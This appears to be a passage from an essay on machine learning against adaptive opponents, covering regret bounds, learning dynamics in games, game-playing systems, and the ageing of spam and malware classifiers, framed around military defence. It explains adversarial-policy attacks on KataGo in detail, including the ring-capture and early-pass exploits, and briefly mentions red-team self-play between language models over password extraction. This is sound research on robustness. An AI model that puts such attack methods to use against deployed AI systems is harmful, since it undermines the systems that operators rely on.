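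Hedge, a randomised descendant of the weighted-majority algorithm, keeps this small. It gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it shrinks each action's weight according to what that action lost or would have lost. Suppose each unit of loss halves a weight, and the patrol starts with a weight of 1 for each of the two depots. A strike on A costs 3 if the patrol is at B, so the weight of guarding B falls to ⅛ and the patrol next goes to A with probability 8/9. After a second strike on A, that probability is 64/65. It would then take six strikes on B to make the weights equal again.

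If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the rate of shrinking suits the number of rounds, the expected regret of Hedge is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

The total can grow with T, but the average per round shrinks. For 10 actions, the average is at most about 0.11 after 100 rounds and 0.011 after 10,000. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, point out that guarantees of this kind need no assumption about how the payoffs come about. They therefore hold even if the enemy chooses each strike after studying all the previous nights.

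At the depots, low regret keeps the average nightly loss from rising much above the minimax value of 0.75. If a share q of the strikes hit A, always guarding A would have lost 1 − q a night and always guarding B would have lost 3q. The smaller of the two is never more than 0.75. With two actions and losses of up to 3, Hedge therefore loses at most about 0.93 a night over 100 nights and 0.77 over 10,000. If the enemy strikes only A, always guarding A loses nothing, so Hedge loses at most about 0.18 a night over 100 nights and 0.02 over 10,000.

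Regret compares the learner only with fixed actions, which is a low standard. If the enemy strikes A for 50 nights and then B for 50, a learner that always guards A loses 50 but has zero regret, because no fixed action does better. A patrol that moved from A to B on the 51st night would have lost nothing.

### How many rounds a war offers

An email filter can go through 10,000 rounds in an afternoon. A depot attacked once a week takes almost two years to reach 100 rounds and 192 years to reach 10,000. The rounds also have to be comparable, with the same actions available and the same consequences for each. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Symbiotic Game and Foundation Models for Cyber Deception Operations*, raise both problems for cyber warfare, where attacker and defender meet only a limited number of times and the game changes between meetings. For example, publishing a software flaw changes what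 both sides know. A front with thousands of drone flights a month offers more rounds, but they stay comparable only until one side brings in a new type of drone or jammer.

People need many rounds to gain an advantage even over very simple opponents. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes an experiment in which Brockbank and colleagues had people play against computers that followed a fixed pattern. The players typically had no visible advantage until they had played tens of rounds.

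Hedge also requires the loss that every action would have brought. The army can work this out for the depots because it sees which one the enemy struck, but often a defender sees only the result of its own action. If it jams one radio frequency and the drones get through, it doesn't know whether jamming another would have stopped them. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give the regret bound for Exp3, a standard algorithm for this case, as √(7TN ln N). For 10 actions and 100 rounds, the bound is about 127, which is more than the learner could lose in total, so it guarantees nothing. After 10,000 rounds it is about 0.13 a round, a level that Hedge's bound reaches after about 70 rounds. A learner may do much better than its bound, but a defender who counts on this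 is assuming an ordinary opponent.

### An enemy with a long memory

Standard regret takes the enemy's moves as given and asks what another action would have lost against them. But the enemy might have moved differently if the defender had acted differently. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t, which can depend on everything the defender has done so far. Standard regret compares the learner's total loss with that of a fixed action y as if the learner could secretly have played y in each round while the enemy went on reacting to its real moves:

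f₁(y) + f₂(x₁, y) + f₃(x₁, x₂, y) + …

Arora and colleagues object that this situation could never arise. They define policy regret, which instead compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by really playing y all along:

f₁(y) + f₂(y, y) + f₃(y, y, y) + …

Standard regret and policy regret can differ as much as possible. Suppose an army switches on a new radar on the first night of a war. The enemy records its signal, finds a way past it, and gets through every night afterwards whatever the defenders do. Had the radar stayed off, the enemy would never have got through. The defenders' standard regret is zero, because no action on any later night would have helped, but their policy regret grows by 1 every night. Arora and colleagues use an opponent of this kind to prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive enemy. The proof works because every algorithm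 makes some first move with positive probability, and a possible enemy punishes that move forever.

A learner can have low regret and still do badly. If there is an action after which the enemy makes every option equally bad, a learner that keeps choosing it has almost no regret, because the alternatives it is compared with do just as badly. An enemy who can run the learner's algorithm can also turn it against the learner. If the enemy sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that Exp3 is about to choose it, Exp3 ends up spreading its choices evenly and keeps losing, about 0.1 a round with 10 actions. If the learner had instead repeated any single action, its average loss would have shrunk towards zero.

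In a game with fixed rules, like the one at the depots, low standard regret keeps the average loss close to 0.75 even if the enemy adapts. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) therefore goes too far, for such a game, when it concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. But low standard regret doesn't show whether a different policy would have led the enemy to do less harm, for instance by giving up.

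A defender can limit policy regret if the enemy's memory is short. Suppose the enemy's reaction depends only on the last m rounds. The defender can then hold each action for a stretch longer than m and treat the whole stretch as one round. The first m rounds of each stretch still reflect the enemy's reaction to the previous action, and the rest show how it responds to the current one. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this change, a bandit algorithm whose standard regret over T rounds grows as T^(1/2) has total policy regret that grows no faster than T^(2/3). At these rates, cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds for policy regret, compared with 100 times as many for standard regret. If the enemy's memory lasted three weeks, the defender would have to keep each tactic for more than three weeks to measure its value. The guarantee does not cover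 an enemy that has a captured radar in its laboratory, because what it learns from the radar does not expire after m rounds.

### Wrong values, missing actions and final losses

The minimax calculation uses the army's own estimate of its losses. If depot A also holds the only spare parts for the army's radars and is really worth 9, the patrol should be there 90% of the time, which would limit the expected loss to 0.9 a night. If the patrol is there only 75% of the time, as before, the expected loss from strikes on A is 2.25 a night.

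An army that doesn't know the payoffs can try to learn them, but a good opponent makes this slow. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who learn a game with unknown payoffs by playing it, each seeing only its own losses. If only the average of each player's past strategies has to approach equilibrium, the two players' combined exploitability after T rounds can shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2). If the strategies they actually play have to approach it, the best possible rate is T^(−1/4), so a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times. A minimax strategy can make all the opponent's actions equally good on average, so as one player approaches such a strategy, the other learns less and less from its results about which action is better.

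The penalty disappears when the learner observes the opponent's actions as well as the result. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves a convergence rate of T^(−1/2) for actual play with this information. Intelligence on how an attack took place can therefore save a learner many rounds.

Actions missing from the model are a worse problem. Suppose nobody thought the enemy could reach a fuel pipeline, C, worth 2. Once the enemy can, it strikes C every night and the army loses 2 a night, however well it divides the patrol between A and B. Low regret doesn't help, because every action on the army's list also loses 2. If the army had included C, it would have guarded A 60% of the time, C 40% and B never, for an expected loss of at most 1.2 a night. Li and Zhu note that models that assign probabilities to unknown quantities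 can handle known unknowns but have difficulty with uncertainties they leave out.

The 0.75 is an expected value, which suits an army that replaces its supplies every day. If A is instead the only headquarters and losing it ends the war, an enemy who attacks it every night has a 94% chance of destroying it within ten nights when the patrol guards it with 75% probability each night. The army should then keep the patrol at A and accept the loss of B. Giving A a higher value makes the patrol guard it more often, but any fixed nightly risk to A still accumulates, as it did for the delivery robot in the crowd.

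Regret is a poor guide here too, because it stops growing once the headquarters is gone. The enemy who never forgives a first move has the same effect on the learner as an absorbing state. Arora and colleagues make a similar connection by comparing their short-memory condition with earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that a learner can succeed in environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes.

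### When both sides learn

The guarantees so far concern one side. If the enemy also learns, the two sides do not settle at the equilibrium in many simple games, so the data may not become stationary.

Sato and colleagues simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors. When a move did better than average, a player used it more often, at a rate proportional to the move's advantage and to how often the player already used it. The researchers gave one player a small bonus for ties at the other's expense. Without the bonus, the players' strategies circled the equilibrium in regular loops. With a bonus of 0.25 or 0.5, where a win is worth 1, some starting points led to chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially and make long-range prediction impossible. Of five starting points examined in detail, three led to chaos with the smaller bonus and four with the larger. Regular and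 chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind a given starting point would produce.

Over time, both players earned exactly the equilibrium average, but their results in single rounds varied more than they would have at equilibrium. Sato and colleagues remark that a risk-averse player would therefore prefer the equilibrium. They note that regular loops are unlikely to last between intelligent opponents, since a player who can extrapolate the other's learning will exploit it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because in both cases there is nothing left to predict.

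Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that strategies normally loop under a large family of low-regret algorithms, which includes a version of Hedge that updates continuously instead of in rounds. If the equilibrium uses every action, as at the depots, then from almost any start the two sides' strategies return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began. When the patrol favours A, the enemy turns to B, the patrol follows, and the enemy goes back to A. A measure of the two sides' combined distance from the equilibrium stays constant throughout the loop, so their strategies never get closer to it, although the average of their strategies over time does approach it. If the only equilibrium has each side playing a single fixed action, the strategies themselves converge.

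Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, cite earlier proofs that when two players both use Hedge (also called multiplicative weights) with a constant learning rate, their play in individual rounds moves away from such an equilibrium towards the extremes. They also prove that the process is chaotic, even in a game as simple as matching pennies. They compare it to two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing from one extreme to the other. Galla and Farmer, in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied randomly generated games with many possible moves, and according to Cheung and Piliouras their simulations also point to chaos when one player's gains tend to be the other's losses.

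The regret bound still holds. Two armies using Hedge, with learning rates that suit the number of nights, will still average close to 0.75 a night at the depots. But on a particular night the patrol may be almost certain to go to one depot, and a third party who had followed the learning could strike the other. A model fitted to last month's strikes may also capture only part of a loop in the armies' play.

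Algorithm designers have found ways to stop the looping. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) summarises a decade of work in which several variants of multiplicative weights failed to converge in actual play, while "optimistic" methods succeeded. These methods use the latest observation as a forecast of the next and adjust to it in advance. The proofs assume that both players follow the method. A laboratory can meet this condition by training a program against copies of itself, as the builders of Go and StarCraft systems have done, but an enemy in war may not follow the method.

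Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail even in training. *NashDreamer* (2026) tested REINFORCE, a basic single-agent algorithm, on rock-paper-scissors with both players starting exactly at the equilibrium. The players' strategies drifted away from it every time, and a larger reward for randomising only slowed the drift.

The good behaviour of the averages also depends on one side's loss being the other's gain. This is often not true in war, since both sides may want to avoid a famine or a nuclear exchange. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces the study of cycles back to an example by Lloyd Shapley. It also cites a proof about one classic learning rule in two-player games whose equilibrium uses every action. If the rule falls into a cycle of more than four steps in such a game, even the average over time fails to converge.

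### Five ways to treat an opponent

Most practical systems give up some of the worst-case guarantee and rely on assumptions about the opponent. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts several dozen algorithms by these assumptions. The categories range from algorithms that ignore changes in the opponent's behavior to algorithms that model how the opponent reasons, and each can fail at the depots in a different way.

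Fictitious play, from 1951, is the oldest example of an algorithm that treats the opponent as stationary. It counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to their frequencies. After 100 strikes on A, it keeps the patrol at A until the opponent has struck B more than 300 times, and it loses 1 on each of those strikes.

The simplest remedy is to forget old data. If the patrol responds only to the last 20 nights, it moves to B after 16 strikes there. But an enemy who knows this can strike B for 16 nights, strike A for the five nights that the patrol then spends at B, and repeat the cycle. The army loses 31 every 21 nights, or about 1.5 a night, twice the minimax value. When both sides learn and forget, play may not settle. Sato and Crutchfield's *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* reports cycles and chaos among learners whose memory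 fades.

Other algorithms are designed for particular kinds of opponent. Minimax-Q, for example, is designed for an opponent that does as much harm as possible, so it learns a minimax strategy for games that run through many situations. Others store responses to a list of known strategies and identify which one the opponent is using. This can be very quick, since the learner only has to recognise the strategy, but it works badly if the opponent adopts one that is not on the list.

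A learner without such a list can build a model of the opponent from observation and replace it when its predictions start to fail. Some algorithms that do this also store old models to recognise a tactic that returns. These algorithms generally assume that the opponent keeps to one strategy for long stretches. If the enemy changes strategy as soon as the model is good enough to use, the model will always be out of date. They also do not account for the possibility that the enemy is reasoning about them.

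The last category, theory of mind, takes this into account. If a naive enemy strikes the richer depot, A, a defender who expects this guards A. An enemy who expects that defender strikes B, and a defender who expects that enemy guards B. One more step brings the enemy back to A, so thinking further ahead helps only if the defender knows how many steps ahead the enemy thinks. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues add that the designer has to specify the naive strategies in advance, and that the methods can require a great deal of computation. In their table, five of the seven entries in this category assume an opponent that doesn't adapt, and the other two allow only slow change.

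A defender can combine a model of the enemy with a limit on its own worst-case loss. Li and Zhu see equilibrium strategies as a default for when the defender has no current information about the attacker, and would supplement them with adaptation when it has some. At the depots, an army that believes the enemy will keep striking A could raise the patrol's share there from 75% to 85%. Its expected loss would fall from 0.75 to 0.45 a night if the enemy does strike A, but rise to 0.85 if the enemy switches to B. The army would be risking 0.10 a night to save 0.30, which is worth doing if it is more than 25% sure that tonight's strike will be on A. Guarding A every night would have the same 25% threshold, but would save 0.75 if the strike is on A and add 0.25 to the loss if it is on B.

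## Experiments with game-playing systems

The depot game has only two actions a side, so a few lines of algebra give its minimax strategy. Nobody can do the same for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, or for the computer war game StarCraft. Programs for such games usually learn by self-play, in which a program plays many millions of games against copies of itself, adjusting to the results as it goes.

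The opponent in self-play keeps changing because it improves whenever the program does. The program therefore always has an opponent at its own level, but it can also cycle without improving, as in the rock-paper-scissors loops. It learns to beat its latest version, forgets how to beat an older one and eventually returns to a strategy it had given up.

### AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and poker

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, partly against its own old versions. Vinyals and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2019, trained a league of programs together. The main agents had to do well against everyone in the league, including past versions. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find any strategy that beat them, even one that would fail against every other opponent. League exploiters trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The main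 agents then had to train against whatever the exploiters found. The final version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

Earlier that year, a professional player had exposed a weakness that such training could miss. AlphaStar had won its first ten games against two professionals. In an eleventh game, against a newer version of the program, Grzegorz Komincz (who plays as MaNa) repeatedly flew a few units into its base. Each time the program turned its army back to defend, he flew them out again, which gave him time to build the army he won with.

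OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. About 80% of its training games were against its current self and the rest against past versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and OpenAI then let the public play it for a few days. By OpenAI's count, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it. The program did not learn from these games, so a team that found a winning approach could use it again.

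Poker programs are designed to find an equilibrium directly, so they come closest to the guarantees for the depots. Many use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself, works out at each decision how much better the other actions would have done, and shifts towards those that would have gained the most. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the program's average strategy approaches equilibrium. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used a variant to compute a strategy for two-player limit hold'em against which even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand.

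No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount, is too large for this. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus therefore computed a coarse strategy in advance and refined it during play. In 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The professionals tried unusual bet sizes to find gaps in its strategy. Overnight, Libratus computed better responses to the sizes they used most, but it did not try to exploit their habits.

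Beating professionals is still weaker evidence than measuring a program's exploitability. In the same year, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling showed that a fairly simple search could find counter-strategies that beat several strong no-limit programs by wide margins.

### How KataGo lost

The most thorough search for such a weakness targeted KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs, which they called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

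Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since its purpose was not to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which it could query freely but whose weights it could not access. An adversary that lost every game would learn little, so training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

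Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead) by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for territory in which the adversary had left stray stones, which human players would have removed as dead. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

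They then trained a second adversary against the repaired version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

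KataGo lost less often to the adversary when it searched more, but it still lost most games. Without search it lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of look-ahead), which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

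Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and did much better, playing without a computer's help. *Human games*, another page of the project's website, records 14 wins in 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server and 6 wins in 9 against Leela Zero. He also won after giving the KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

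A forum post in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* dates the discovery of the weakness to about 2020 or 2021. The post is by lightvector, the name under which KataGo's developer, David Wu, publishes the program. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them, although many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo. Ordinary opponents had no reason to build such rings, so years of ordinary play rarely tested KataGo against them.

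### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against KataGo's defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

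In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of Wu's defence and two other defences. They trained new attacks against each defended program, because a defence that stops only the attack it was built for gives little protection against an opponent who can change the attack.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it won most of its games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different kind of network. Leading Go programs had used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might evaluate the safety of a group by a local rule that fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision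 transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans when using 32,768 visits.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, end of 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on more attacks, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
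| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Separately trained adversary, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The final KataGo of the arms race beat all eight earlier adversaries, but its defence against their rings did not generalise well to new ones, even though humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The transformer also lost, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, and so neither loses because of the misjudgement.

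Training the ninth adversary took 26% of the compute that had gone into the KataGo it faced, and the separately trained one took less than 5%. But most of KataGo's compute had gone into learning Go. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. So a defender who has seen an attack can stop it with relatively little compute, but an attacker can find another with much less than it took to train the program originally.

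### A champion and a new network

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months. He lost the first game after making a serious error in a winning position. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake and later split a large group of KataGo's stones in two. The accounts describe strong conventional play and no ring attack.

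Shin remarked that KataGo takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. A well-prepared opponent can plan around this weakness, but three games are not much evidence. Shin said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones, and International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that an even game was currently impossible to win. The world's best player thus needed a two-stone start to win by conventional means, while Pelrine could give an earlier version nine stones and still win with the ring attack.

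Shortly after the match, KataGo's developers began to move to transformer networks. According to KataGo's website, its training run includes more than 106 million games. The site rates the networks only on games against each other, which the developers warn may mildly inflate the ratings. These ratings can show that a new network usually beats an old one, but not whether the new network is still vulnerable to rings.

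### Why a high average does not limit the worst loss

Suppose situations of type s occur with probability pₛ, and a program loses a share ℓₛ of the games in which they occur. Its overall loss rate is the sum of pₛ × ℓₛ over all types. If ordinary opponents produce a ring once in 10,000 games and the program loses all of those games, rings add 0.01 percentage points to its loss rate. An opponent who can produce a ring in every game raises pₛ to 1, and the program loses every time. Another million games against ordinary opponents would hardly change the average and would provide little information about the worst case.

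Only the mix of positions changed between KataGo's training and its defeats, so this is a covariate shift. The rules of Go stayed the same, and the copy of KataGo was frozen. Fixed rules therefore do not guarantee stationary data when an opponent can choose which situations arise.

The win rates also give a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, since a better attack might win more often. If the players draw lots for colours, the match is symmetric, so its minimax value is a 50% chance of winning. KataGo with 4,096 visits won only 2.7% of its games against the ring attack, which suggests an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points at that setting.

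However, Wang and colleagues let the attacker play against a frozen copy of its target as often as needed, which is a large advantage over an enemy that has no copy and must learn from encounters in the field. An enemy that captured or bought the system would gain a similar advantage, at least until the defenders updated theirs. The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that an attack trained on one system may work poorly on another. But Pelrine's results show that a person can sometimes learn the idea behind an attack and use it against other systems.

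### From the board to the battlefield

KataGo lost under conditions unusually favourable to machine learning. War lacks most of those conditions, but only some of the differences concern stationarity or ergodicity.

The rules of Go are stationary. A stone has the same effect now as it had in KataGo's first training game, so old games remain useful. In war, the effect of jamming a radio frequency can change with the weather, the equipment and the enemy's countermeasures. A record of successful jamming may therefore become misleading even if the enemy keeps attacking in the same places and at the same times.

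The closed list of moves also matters for stationarity. KataGo could consider every move in the ring attack because the rules list all legal moves in advance. In war, an enemy may introduce a weapon that no simulator contained. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, note that most simulations keep a team's capabilities and membership fixed, so learners get too little practice with changes in either. But a move may also be missing because the designers forgot to include it. If the enemy could have struck the fuel pipeline all along, for example, adding that move corrects the simulator and does not reflect a change in the world.

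Whether a player can start afresh after a loss bears on ergodicity. A Go program can lose thousands of games in training and start each new one on an empty board. In the Libratus match, both players received a full stack of chips before every hand, so gains and losses added up across hands and nobody could go broke. Average winnings over many hands were therefore a sensible goal. An army that loses its only long-range radar has to fight the next battle without it, and some defeats leave an army unable to fight again, so there are no later battles to include in an average.

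The millions of replays are a matter of sample size, which is separate from ergodicity and stationarity. Like the depot attacked once a week, a war may offer too few comparable rounds to learn from, even if nothing changes. By contrast, KataGo's volunteers recently contributed more than 400,000 training games in one week.

Whether payoffs are known is also a separate question from ergodicity and stationarity. A Go program can learn from wins and losses, but a commander who must weigh a bridge against a platoon has no agreed scale for comparing them. Asher and colleagues warn that an agent that simply acts optimally could cause catastrophic losses if the mission changes unexpectedly.

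A war may also lack an agreed winner. Two governments can both claim victory, or both end the war worse off than they started. Even in a board game, the result depends on agreed scoring. In the first attack on KataGo, human players would have counted the same final position differently.

### Better simulators and broader training

Asher and colleagues acknowledge these differences, writing that current algorithms do not generalise to goals, capabilities or teams absent from their training. They still consider reinforcement learning the most promising route to autonomous military manoeuvre. On this view, developers should put more of war's variety into the simulator, because a program trained with missing teammates, broken sensors and many kinds of enemy is less likely to face a battle completely unlike its training.

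Researchers can also make the training opponents look for weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the environment and the opponent together to create demanding training games. Another method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a finished program fails. Unlike the method Wang and colleagues used, it doesn't require training a new adversary. Such searches take less compute, which matters because finding attacks used most of the compute in the arms race over KataGo.

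Recent experiments with language models give this approach some support. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attacking and defending models against each other. Defenders that faced attackers still in training improved faster and ended up more robust than those that faced frozen attackers, and the gains extended to tests not used in training. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models wrote attacks and defences for a puzzle in which an attacker tries to extract a password from a guarded system. Within ten rounds of generating new defences, none of the attackers tested could get the password. This result is less informative because those attackers did not adapt to the new defences, and KataGo's defenders had also found fixed attacks easy to stop.

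Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. They also suggest methods that aim more directly at equilibrium, such as DeepNash, which learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. Another possibility is to let the defending program update itself while attackers look for a weakness. The experiments did not test this, because the attackers faced programs that did not update.

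A military defence can also be useful without being perfect. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but 4% when KataGo used 4,096. If an attack needs more resources than the enemy has, or takes longer to find than the system stays in service, the weakness may never matter. But the defenders would need to know how hard the enemy can search, which they can easily underestimate if their own search has found nothing.

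Simulators also let a program make fatal mistakes in war without losing real ships or people. It can lose the same simulated aircraft carrier a million times while learning which routes are too dangerous, whereas a navy that learned by trial and error at sea would soon lose all its carriers. How well the program's training applies to a real war depends on what the simulator leaves out. If its designers do not know about a new type of mine, the program may learn to avoid every danger in the simulator and still send a real carrier through a minefield.

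## Measurements from spam, malware and intrusion detection

The Go programs lost mostly to opponents that researchers had built to beat them. In cyber defence, learning filters have faced real spammers and malware authors for more than twenty years, and archives hold millions of these opponents' messages and programs, usually dated. Researchers can therefore train a filter on one year's files, test it on the next year's and measure how fast it gets worse. Such data are rare in war, because armies see far fewer attacks, record them less consistently and often keep the records secret.

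### A filter that expects the spammer to respond

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to build the opponent's response into the spam filter. They started from naive Bayes, a standard method that learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence from the words in a message. Their simulated spammer gained 20 points for every spam message that got through and lost 1 point for each change to a message. It made the fewest changes that would get a message through, and left the message alone if it needed more than 20.

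The improved filter reasons backwards from the message it receives. If A(x) is what the spammer makes of an original message x, the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′ is

P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over all x for which A(x) = x′

A harmless-looking message becomes suspicious if many spam messages would end up looking like it after the spammer's changes.

One of the two test collections came from a linguistics mailing list and contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 after the simulated spammer changed them. The improved filter missed 93 of the changed messages. It also flagged no legitimate messages by mistake, whereas the ordinary filter flagged two. The simulated spammer seldom sends anything unaltered, so a message that resembles unaltered spam is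 probably legitimate. Against a second kind of spammer, with fewer changes to choose from, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved one missed 164.

These figures depend on how much information each side has. The spammer knew the filter exactly, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised as unrealistic. The filter had the spammer's cost for each change and the value of a delivered message, much as the school in the bookshelf game knew the price of a book. The spammer also didn't expect the filter to anticipate its changes.

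When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter continue for many rounds, the two never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's score alternated between two values. The spammer dropped features it had exploited in one round because they looked suspicious in the next. The filter then stopped treating them as suspicious, and the spammer went back to them. Two learning armies can fall into the same kind of loop at the depots. Dalvi and colleagues also point out that learners designed for changing data don't account for this kind of endogenous non-stationarity.

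### How a random split lets a classifier learn from the future

Most researchers used to test malware classifiers by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divided their files at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated until each part had been the test set. This is a fair test if the data are stationary. But malware comes in families of closely related variants, and new families keep appearing.

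Suppose a family with ten variants first appears in 2016. When one variant is in the test part, the chance that all nine of its relatives are there too is about one in a billion, so the classifier has almost certainly trained on a close relative. A classifier in actual use would have had no relatives to train on when the family first appeared. Splitting the data by date removes this advantage, because every training file is then older than every test file.

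Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on Android malware. They took 129,728 apps, dated from January 2014 to December 2016, from AndroZoo, a public archive of more than 8.5 million. They labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded the rest. About 10% of the sample was malware, within the 6% to 18.8% range of estimates for Android apps in general. They trained on the apps from 2014 and tested month by month on those from 2015 and 2016.

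They reported results as F₁ scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). DREBIN, a well-known classifier, scored 0.91 with ten-fold cross-validation and 0.58 with the split by date. The score of MaMaDroid, which classifies apps by the order in which they call Android's functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The main problem was missed malware. DREBIN caught an average of 48% of malware per month and MaMaDroid 20%, although roughly three quarters of the apps they flagged were malicious.

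A high proportion of malware in the test set can hide this decay. MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with cross-validation and 0.96 with the split by date. A program that calls every app malware would score 0.95 on such a test set, so the small drop is not good evidence that the classifier hardly ages.

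To compare how classifiers age, the study proposes a measure called area under time, or AUT. If f₁, f₂, …, fₙ are the scores in n successive months, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.7 every month. A defender who can retrain monthly would prefer the first, and one who can't retrain for a year would probably prefer the second. Similarly, in the study, DREBIN beat a deep neural network for the first few months, but the network had the higher AUT over two years, at 0.64. AUT also gives every missed app the same weight, although one piece of ransomware can destroy a firm that would survive a thousand unwanted advertisements.

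### Newer records, and failures that have nothing to do with time

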